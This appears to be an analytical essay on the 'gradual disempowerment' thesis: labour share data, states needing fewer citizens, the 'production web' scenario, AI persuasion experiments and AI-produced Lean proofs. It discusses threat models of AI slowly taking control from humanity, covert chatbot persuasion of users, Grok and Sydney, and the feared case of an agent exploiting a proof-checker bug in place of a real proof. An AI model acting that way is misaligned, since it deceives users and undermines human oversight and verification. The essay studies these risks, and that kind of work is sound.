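**Gaps in regulation.** An employer has to pay at least the minimum wage, contribute to social security and keep the workplace safe. Software has few equivalent costs. Some laws do cover AI, such as those against discriminatory lending, which apply whether a person or a program refuses the loan, so Kulveit and colleagues overstate the gap when they say that AI operates in "a regulatory vacuum". The difference in cost is probably the easiest of the four pressures for a legislature to reduce, because it could tax AI more and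 employment less.

The expectation that AI will take over a job can discourage people from investing in the skills it requires, even before AI is any good at it. If a bank expects software to take over lending in five years, it has little reason to train new loan officers now, and students have little reason to learn how to assess credit. The bank will then need the software even if it arrives late or works badly, and will lack the trained staff to go back to human lending.

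The first three pressures depend on AI systems being able to do the work about as well as people, or more cheaply. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Korinek and Stiglitz in arguing that AI could compete with people across nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few tasks to move to.

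### Where the labour share stands now

Kulveit and colleagues describe today's economy as one in which people mostly make things for other people, and they support this with two figures for the United States. Consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. The labour share, the part of GDP that pays for people's work, has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century.

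The first figure is about right, but it has been less stable than the paper suggests. According to *Shares of gross domestic product*, a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, consumer spending was about 60 per cent of GDP in the 1960s and 67.9 per cent in 2024. In 1944, at the height of the war effort, it was only 48.4 per cent. So an economy can devote half its output to things that households don't buy, although in 1944 an elected government made that choice.

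In FRED's *Share of Labour Compensation in GDP at Current National Prices*, the series that the paper cites, the labour share fell from 62.8 per cent in 1950, the first year covered, to 56.8 per cent in 2023, its lowest value. More recent figures come from other measures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the share for businesses outside farming at 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's gross income.

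The decline in these headlines doesn't fit well as the start of what Kulveit and colleagues predict, because it began well before today's AI. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), an analysis by New York Fed staff, finds that the labor share stayed near 63 per cent until the early 2000s and then began a long decline. The fall since the pandemic resembles those that followed earlier recessions.

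Workers' share of income also depends heavily on how income is measured. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, point out that gross income includes money that neither workers nor owners receive. Nearly 17 cents of every dollar covers wear on buildings, machines and software, and roughly another 10 cents goes to sales taxes, tariffs, corporate taxes and similar charges. Once they leave these out, workers' pay and benefits come to 68.3 per cent of private income, about the same as in the late 1940s. But their figures also show that the part of net income that clearly goes to owners of capital has risen from 17 per cent in 2000 to 22.6 per cent, with the largest jump in 2020 and 2021, before the release of today's AI tools.

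| Workers' pay as a share of | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 56.8% (2023) | 62.8% (1950) |
| Output of businesses outside farming | 52.7% (third quarter of 2026) | About 63% for much of the post-war period |
| Gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | At least half in every full year since 1929 |
| Private income after depreciation and taxes | 68.3% (second quarter of 2026) | About 69% (late 1940s), about 75% (1970s) |

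In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken examines whether AI has reduced the share of income that goes to workers. If machines become 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages and firms respond by using about 10 per cent more machinery per worker, they still divide their spending between machines and workers in nearly the same way, and the labour share holds steady. But AI agents can replace some workers almost perfectly, so firms might use 30 per cent more machinery per worker instead, and the labour share would fall. After excluding taxes on production, such as tariffs, Prakken found no decline between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early 2026.

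The American data do not yet show AI pushing down workers' share of income, but they don't refute the prediction either. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse shortly before machines can do every task. If that model is right, several good years for workers would be little evidence of what comes later.

### What a smaller share would mean

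Workers' total income is their share of output multiplied by total output, so it can rise or fall when that share shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. If AI then raises output to 1,000 units, workers will earn more than before only if their share stays above 6%.

| | Total output | Labour share | Labour income | All other income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
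| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| After AI, larger share | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| After AI, smaller share | 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 970 |

With a 10 per cent share, workers earn two-thirds more than before. But they used to receive most of the economy's income, and now the rest of the economy receives nine times as much as they do, so firms that want to grow will pay less attention to what workers buy. This loss of influence is relative disempowerment. With a 3 per cent share, workers lose the same kind of influence and their income also halves. Their income falls whenever their share is below 6 per cent, since 6 per cent of 1,000 is the 60 units they started with.

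The arithmetic leaves out prices, among other things that would matter in practice. If AI made medicine and legal advice nearly free, 30 units might buy more than 60 did, but they might buy much less if data centres bid up the price of land and electricity. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the second possibility, in which an economy grows richer while necessities become unaffordable. That could end in absolute disempowerment.

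Workers who own shares would also receive some of the 970 units, though it is disputed whether ownership would protect them for long. Governments can also redistribute income. In the example, a tax of just over 3 per cent on all other income would bring workers back to 60 units, so preventing poverty could be very cheap for such a rich economy. The harder problem is that people would then depend on whoever collects the tax and decides how to share it out. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that redistribution shifts the burden from the economy to the state, which gains economic leverage over its citizens just as it comes to need them less.

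### What states need from people

States need people in at least four ways, and AI could reduce each of them.

- **Taxes.** A government that lives on taxes from its workers has reason to educate them and keep them healthy. If most revenue came from the profits of AI firms, it would have more reason to look after the data centres.
- **Soldiers and police.** Security forces can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Autonomous weapons might do neither.
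- **Officials.** Civil servants and judges apply rules with some discretion, and citizens can question them. Software takes no bribes and builds no rival power base, which makes it attractive to good and bad rulers alike.
- **Compliance.** Even ordinary tasks such as collecting taxes depend on most people cooperating without force. With enough automated surveillance, a government could manage with less goodwill.

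Citizens might like the results at first. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state that hands decisions to AI could have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. States would also be under pressure to automate because their rivals were doing it. Elections could continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

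The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say such states become less responsive because untaxed citizens take less part in politics and rulers can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and elite. They use this as an illustration and don't test how often it happens.

### Do states treat people well because they need them?

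David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past two or three centuries because those states needed them. He said countries that educated people and gave them political power had better armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, and AI would remove that limit.

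Duvenaud also thinks governments would have a new reason to restrict freedom. At present most people have jobs and can't spend all day blocking roads. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing but free time, he argues, a state that still allowed today's forms of protest might collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing political power just when they had more time and better tools to make trouble. Duvenaud agreed and said this trouble would provoke the crackdown. Governments currently have to let people move freely so they can get to work, and this restraint would also disappear.

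History fits Duvenaud's claim only in part. Slave owners in the American South depended completely on the work of enslaved people and treated them brutally to get it. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates today, foreigners do most of the work and cannot vote, while citizens receive generous benefits even though the state hardly needs their taxes. So a state's need for someone's work doesn't protect that person unless they can refuse to do it. The two Gulf states also show that citizens can live comfortably without having much power.

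Some democracies have survived large resource incomes. Norway, where all adults could vote by 1913, found oil in 1969 and is still a democracy. Botswana became independent in 1966, discovered diamonds a year later and has held competitive elections ever since. Researchers disagree about the general pattern. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found in 2011 that growing resource income did not make them more autocratic.

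Norway and Botswana are relevant because they already had working elections when oil and diamonds made them rich, as today's democracies would if AI made them rich. The comparison is imperfect because Norway also taxes its residents heavily, and both countries need human police officers, soldiers and civil servants. An AI-run state might need none of these, so the experience of resource-rich states may understate the danger.

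The history of the vote also only partly fits Duvenaud's account. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, during a war it was fighting with conscripts, as the account would predict. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime, and French women, who kept farms and factories running during the First World War, could not vote until 1944. The timing in these cases seems to have depended on campaigns, parties and beliefs as well as on what the state needed.

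The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offered a different explanation in 2000, arguing that elites in western Europe widened the vote because they feared revolution. This would weaken Duvenaud's point about productive workers but make his point about soldiers and police more important. If people won the vote because elites feared revolt, an automated security force would threaten their vote even in a country where everyone still had a job.

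Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but he told Wiblin that he has no decisive account of why people could not go on receiving a small share of the machines' wealth forever. He is more confident that they would be in a very vulnerable position. The evidence supports this claim more easily, because laws and customs might protect people who have nothing to withhold, but those people would have little recourse if the protection failed.

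### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a way firms might stop needing human customers too. He and Stuart Russell, whom *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes, call it the production web.

Suppose a mining company replaces its managers with AI systems. It can now agree on a contract in seconds, so it prefers to sell to a smelter that can do the same. The smelter supplies an automated robot maker, which sells robots to the mine and to an automated power company. The power company supplies them all with electricity. A family-owned supplier that takes a week to answer an offer loses their business. Each firm has made a sensible choice, but once the group can produce everything it needs, it doesn't depend on human workers or customers and has no commercial reason to keep the air and water fit for people. In Critch and Russell's story, people see the problem but can't agree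 on when or how far to slow down.

In 2024, Critch estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would go extinct by gradually ceding control to AI after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work as well as people) arrives. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is a personal judgement, and *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes it without endorsing it.

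This story overlooks the mine's shareholders. If they take their profits as dividends, they will spend some of the money on food, houses and holidays, so the web will still serve human customers, even if only a few. For the web to stop serving people entirely, the owners would have to leave nearly all the profits in the business. Competition could push them towards this, because a firm that reinvests everything grows faster than one that pays dividends. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves.

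An economy turning into a production web would devote a shrinking share of its output to consumer goods and a growing share to machines, power stations and computers. There was no sign of this in the United States up to 2024, when consumer spending was a larger share of GDP than in the 1960s. The consumption share is worth tracking because, unlike the labour share, it shows whether firms still produce for people.

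### How money and policy reinforce each other

A government could break up a production web, tax it or require firms to keep people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would act in time, because economic power can buy political power. They cite tobacco companies, which spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes. AI companies also have a reason to oppose rules that would reduce their profits. If they succeed, they earn more and can spend more on opposing the next rule. Meanwhile, displaced workers have less money for their own campaigns. AI systems could also strengthen this loop through culture, by shaping what voters believe.

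Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a similar loop mathematically. In this loop, business money funds campaigns and the media, regulation decides which industries make a profit, and governments that move from one visible crisis to the next lose the staff who could plan further ahead. Without countermeasures, human institutions in the simulation take 15 to 20 years to lose the ability to recover. With rules that let people contest decisions and that reserve some attention for important but less visible problems, the loss takes 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on Sahoo's assumptions about how strongly each part of the loop affects the others, which he did not estimate from real governments. The simulation therefore shows that such a loop could leave people unable to regain influence, but it does not predict when that would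 happen.

The same links can work in people's favour. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that the connections between institutions do not inherently favour human values, so voters can use the state to restrain business just as business can use its money to influence the state. Many governments now restrain tobacco companies with heavy taxes and advertising bans, but this took decades, and the voters who demanded it still had jobs, paid taxes and could threaten to remove a government. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A society could interrupt that progress if it resisted early enough, but the longer it waited, the more it would have to rely on the vote alone.

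## How could ideas produced by AI change culture and belief?

Voters can restrain companies and governments only if they want to, and what they want depends partly on what they read, watch and tell one another. *Gradual Disempowerment* therefore also examines culture, in which it includes beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. Harari similarly fears that machines will invent a society's stories, but Kulveit and colleagues base their concern on a theory of how ideas spread.

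### Ideas and their human hosts

The theory, known as cultural evolution, treats an idea a little like a species. The argument has five steps:

1. Ideas vary. No two cooks make a stew in quite the same way.
2. Some versions spread further than others. A good recipe spreads because people enjoy the food, while a chain letter spreads because it frightens people into copying it.
3. Until now, every idea has needed people to remember it, repeat it and act on it.
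4. This limited the harm an idea could do. A belief that ruined its community tended to disappear when that community lost out to its neighbours.
5. AI systems can invent ideas, pass them on and choose between them, so a harmful idea could last even if the people around it were doing badly.

The limit on harm was always imperfect, as Kulveit and colleagues concede. European courts executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft over about three centuries, and most of the towns that held the trials survived. People have also fought bad ideas deliberately, through teaching, criticism and moderation. That defence could still work in a culture full of AI if the critics could find an audience.

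AI already produces some of the ideas people encounter. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of US news articles. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to enter more personal parts of culture, since a chatbot can offer more patience and affection than many people get from their friends.

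AI can also affect which ideas succeed. Mowafak Allaham put 712 real queries about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and found that about 16 per cent of the sources they cited were AI-generated, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Academic peer review may be the clearest current example. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews for a large machine-learning conference and found that AI had written or heavily edited 21 per cent of them. These reviews put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant, and their scores were a point higher on average. Ambitious researchers now have some reason to write papers that appeal to AI reviewers, although human chairs still decide which papers are accepted.

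Culture could also change faster. Most people needed years to learn to recognise spam email, but AI systems could test new ways of fooling them much more quickly. Finally, developers train new models partly on internet text, which includes the output of older models, so an idea can pass from one generation of models to the next.

### The Sydney personality

Kulveit and colleagues give an example of a pattern that may have spread this way. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing Chat found that it sometimes took on a personality called Sydney, which was moody, defensive about its identity and occasionally hostile. They posted their conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so descriptions of Sydney became available as training text for later models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, would behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. AI companies now usually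 adjust their public chatbots to prevent this.

The case suggests that a quirk of one company's product can turn up in another's without anyone planning it. But it doesn't show that an idea can spread without people, since people spread Sydney because they found it funny or alarming. The imitation is also weak evidence, since the same model can imitate Sherlock Holmes. A better test would compare how easily models adopt Sydney's manner and that of equally famous characters. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say the actual harm has been small, and the companies' success in suppressing Sydney suggests that people were still in control of it.

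### How well chatbots persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a chat of about nine minutes. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from a similar model.

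Giving AI models personal information added less than half a point to their persuasiveness on average, although many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. Facts, or claims that looked like facts, helped much more. Models were 27 per cent more persuasive when they were told to provide information than when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

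*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an older meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants, which found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes. Newer models do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

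The AI seems to have won by writing more and writing faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Participants could hardly tell which partners made things up, and false claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

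AI also affected how much people gave to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chat with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In most such experiments, researchers pay people to have an argument they might never have sought out. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built the chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to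 everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other groups used an ordinary version, and some of those users had a single openly persuasive chat at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved participants' views by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open chat moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open chat would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample.

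Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Even with economic news and conversation prompts added to create more openings, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. But the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations among people who received the arguments because of the experiment. Users also became slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

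A determined company could go further than Velez and colleagues did, for example by training a model to persuade instead of just changing its instructions. They also ran a smaller test in which they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, which moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. Slanted answers can therefore persuade people reasonably well when the subject comes up. But elections and voting made up only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, so the slant of a chatbot's answers about work, money or friendship may matter more for culture than anything it could say about candidates.

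### How long the effects last

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, with 2,306 participants, the chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than supporters. All the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports how much of the shift was left some weeks later, which can be set beside the other follow-ups:

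| Persuader | Follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot favourable to social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | About 60% |
| Chatbots for election candidates (PsyPost) | Some weeks | About a third |
| GPT-4o on political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| AI systems that competed with experts (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |
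| Human persuaders in the same experiments | 5–10 months | 5%, no longer detectable |

The studies used different questions and models, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but most of the effect of one conversation seems to disappear within a year. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants weekly and saw no clear sign that covert persuasion built up.

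### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots can also make people's beliefs more accurate. Across nine trials cited by Velez and colleagues, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average, a larger effect than the open chat in Velez and colleagues' own study had on views about basic income. However, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so whether a chatbot makes beliefs more or less accurate depends on its instructions.

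Corrections may also work least well on people who distrust the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions and found that perceived political bias made it less persuasive (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*). In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants who trusted AI less rated an automated fact-checker as more biased. Knowing that a machine wrote something seems to matter less. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages moved views on policies by almost 10 points out of 100, and that labeling their source made no significant difference.

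### Suggestions while people write

A writing assistant can influence someone without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, which changed both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards.

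Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. The attitudes of those who saw biased autocomplete suggestions moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't notice the bias. Even people who used none of the suggested text changed their views. beSpacific reports that the same kind of suggestions had less effect as static text. The researchers tried warning people before or after the task, but one of them, Mor Naaman, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that nothing helped.

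*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When AI suggestions appear, writers judge and extend the AI's ideas instead of searching their memories for their own. Someone writing about the death penalty might never recall the case that first made her oppose it.

These studies used suggestions that researchers had deliberately biased, and measured attitudes soon after the task, so they don't show that ordinary autocomplete has a strong political slant or that the change in attitudes lasts. But people see writing suggestions far more often than they debate politics with a chatbot, so the lack of long-term follow-ups is a serious gap.

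### Narrower writing and research

An AI assistant could make people's writing more alike even if it promotes no opinion. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies of this effect. In one, by Doshi and Hauser, AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar. In another, Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that AI made their style more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

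Abdulhai and colleagues think the meaning changes too. They randomly assigned 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, with or without access to a chatbot. Extensive use was associated with nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and people with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

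Their editing test avoids this problem. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and gave them to three companies' models with the same expert feedback the students had received. The students had made small revisions that went in different directions, while the models made larger ones that all went in much the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. In a grammar edit, a model changed this to a claim that America wasn't ready until it could introduce them efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

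*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) objects that most of this literature compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. Most real writing will probably fall in between, and a writer who rejects bad edits may lose very little.

In science, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but samples of AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. The main reason seems to be that AI works best where data are plentiful. This result is observational and mostly about older kinds of machine learning, and it concerns scientists' choice of problems more than ideas that came from a machine. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance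 Science?* (2026) finds that AI use is associated with more novel and more cited research, depending on how scientists use it. Both findings could be true, because individual papers can be more original while the papers as a group cover a narrower range of topics.

### Print, broadcasting and recommendation algorithms

People have worried about most new media, and culture has adapted to them. Kulveit and colleagues argue, much as Harari does, that AI is different because earlier media left people to do the creating. Broadcasting gave a few people enormous influence and probably reduced variety, since a whole country could watch the same programme on the same evening. But people still wrote the programme, and viewers could discuss it the next day, whereas a chatbot can give each user a different answer that nobody else sees.

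Recommendation algorithms are a closer comparison. They already select what billions of people watch, and human creators already adapt their work to suit them. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) points out that search and recommendation systems rank existing documents and leave users to judge them. A language model merges many sources into one fluent answer, which makes it easy to skip that judgement. The same AI system can also write a text, recommend it and supply training material for its successor, roles that earlier media kept separate.

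However, the effect that Velez and colleagues measured for covert persuasion is similar in size to the effect of campaign advertisements on how voters see candidates, and democracies have long functioned with such advertisements.

### The model or its owner

In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use this to illustrate the fear that a company could change a chatbot's instructions to steer what its users believe. If a company or government succeeded, influence would pass to a few people, as in Harari's warning about American technology companies.

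Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that providers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them. According to *Playing with the dials of belief*, outsiders can see little of how providers choose these settings or how often they change them. Auditors could still ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers, since covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what it writes.

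The persuasion and autocomplete experiments mostly concern this kind of directed influence, because researchers told the AI which side to take. But in the case of the essay edits, presumably nobody at the three companies decided that students should be more favourable to self-driving cars. Lin and colleagues found another unplanned effect. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though they had been instructed to stick to facts. Replacing a company's owners would not remove effects like these, so they are better evidence for gradual disempowerment than Grok is.

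### From influence to loss of control

Suppose every popular chatbot slightly favoured the same view of how to raise children. No family would notice, but over a generation the advice might change what a country regards as normal. This would require small effects to build up over years and rival models to favour the same view. Norms often change anyway, so this would be a loss of control only if parents who disliked the result could no longer find other advice or persuade anyone to follow it.

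Kulveit and colleagues compare a mild version of this loss to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art reaches more people than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. The comparison is awkward because those peoples lost their influence largely through conquest and the seizure of their land, whereas a gradual process would have to produce a similar result without force.

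There is hardly any direct evidence yet for the more radical prediction that ideas could flourish without people to hold them. In every persuasion experiment, success still depended on persuading a person. A direct test would track ideas that pass between AI systems and affect people who never believed them. The peer reviews come closest, since a paper could succeed because it suits AI reviewers even if few human readers think it important.

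## What is lost when people cannot understand what AI produces?

A paper might be correct even if it appeals to AI reviewers but few human readers. In 2026, AI systems produced results that are certainly correct but that nobody can fully explain yet. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified when people have checked it by methods their field accepts, such as repeating an experiment or having a computer check a proof, and understood when the field's members can also explain, defend and contest it.

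School mathematics shows the difference between checking a proof and understanding why its result is true. The first odd numbers add up to squares: 1 + 3 is 4, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16. Algebra proves that this always works. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². A reader can check every step and still feel that the result is a coincidence. Square tiles make the reason visible. Three tiles laid along two adjacent sides of a single tile make a two-by-two square, and five more make a three-by-three square. Each odd number after 1 is the number of tiles needed to extend one square to the next, so the totals have to be squares.

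### How a computer settles that a theorem is true

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A user states a theorem precisely and gives a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Checking the steps requires no insight into the argument, just as someone can check a long addition without knowing what the numbers are for.

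Lean checks a proof only against the statement written in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that two positive cubes never add up to a third, and likewise for all higher powers. A careless Lean version might state this for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it. So people have to read the statement even if they never read the proof.

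Reading a theorem's formal statement can take a lot of work. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not said that it did. Another company, Axiom, used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones.

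A written proof can also fail to correspond to the Lean proof released with it. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed this for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Anyone studying the written proof would be learning from an argument that the computer had never checked.

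The kernel itself could contain bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Lean's developers recommend running important proofs through several separately written checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Breitner also wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

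### How far mathematicians understand the Riemann proof

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a nineteenth-century formula estimates how many there are below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the formula is off by about 38,000. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million. The hypothesis itself is that all the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line.

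On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. A written version would run to 60,000 pages, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, but later called that figure a joke.

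Mathematicians had proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and verification alone now lets them drop the "if". But they can't yet say why the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying a few days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

They do know roughly how the proof goes. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the argument, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that use the estimate. Zeros off the line would come in pairs, one on each side, and the one on the right would make a certain weighted sum over primes exceed a limit. So if the sum stays below that limit over long enough stretches of numbers, no such zero can exist, and every zero must lie on the line.

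The hard part is showing that the sum stays below the limit. For primes up to *x*, the proof uses a chain of about √*x* theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. If *x* is a trillion, the chain has about a million links. Attempts to rewrite the proof for human readers have so far stopped at this step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page working guide written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the estimate. However, it reduces the estimate to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation and says that it leaves out the key arithmetic bound.

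Some philosophers would not call Alpöge's result a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people must be able to share a proof, understand it and gain insight from it. This describes well what mathematicians want from a proof, but the disagreement is mostly about the word "proof", since the theorem is true either way.

An argument can also be wrong even when people can understand it. Torres reports that on the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and another expert had already spent months on it. Within hours, readers told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

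### When people can recover understanding

People made sense of another famous AI result much faster. The 3-SAT problem asks whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, because 30 variables allow about a billion combinations and 60 allow about a billion billion. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation, and a Claude model had found its core algorithm without human input. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

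The kind of result probably made a difference. A single algorithm is enough to refute the hypothesis, and researchers can follow an algorithm step by step, try it on small cases and look for parts to leave out. But a number theorist whom Torres cites says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

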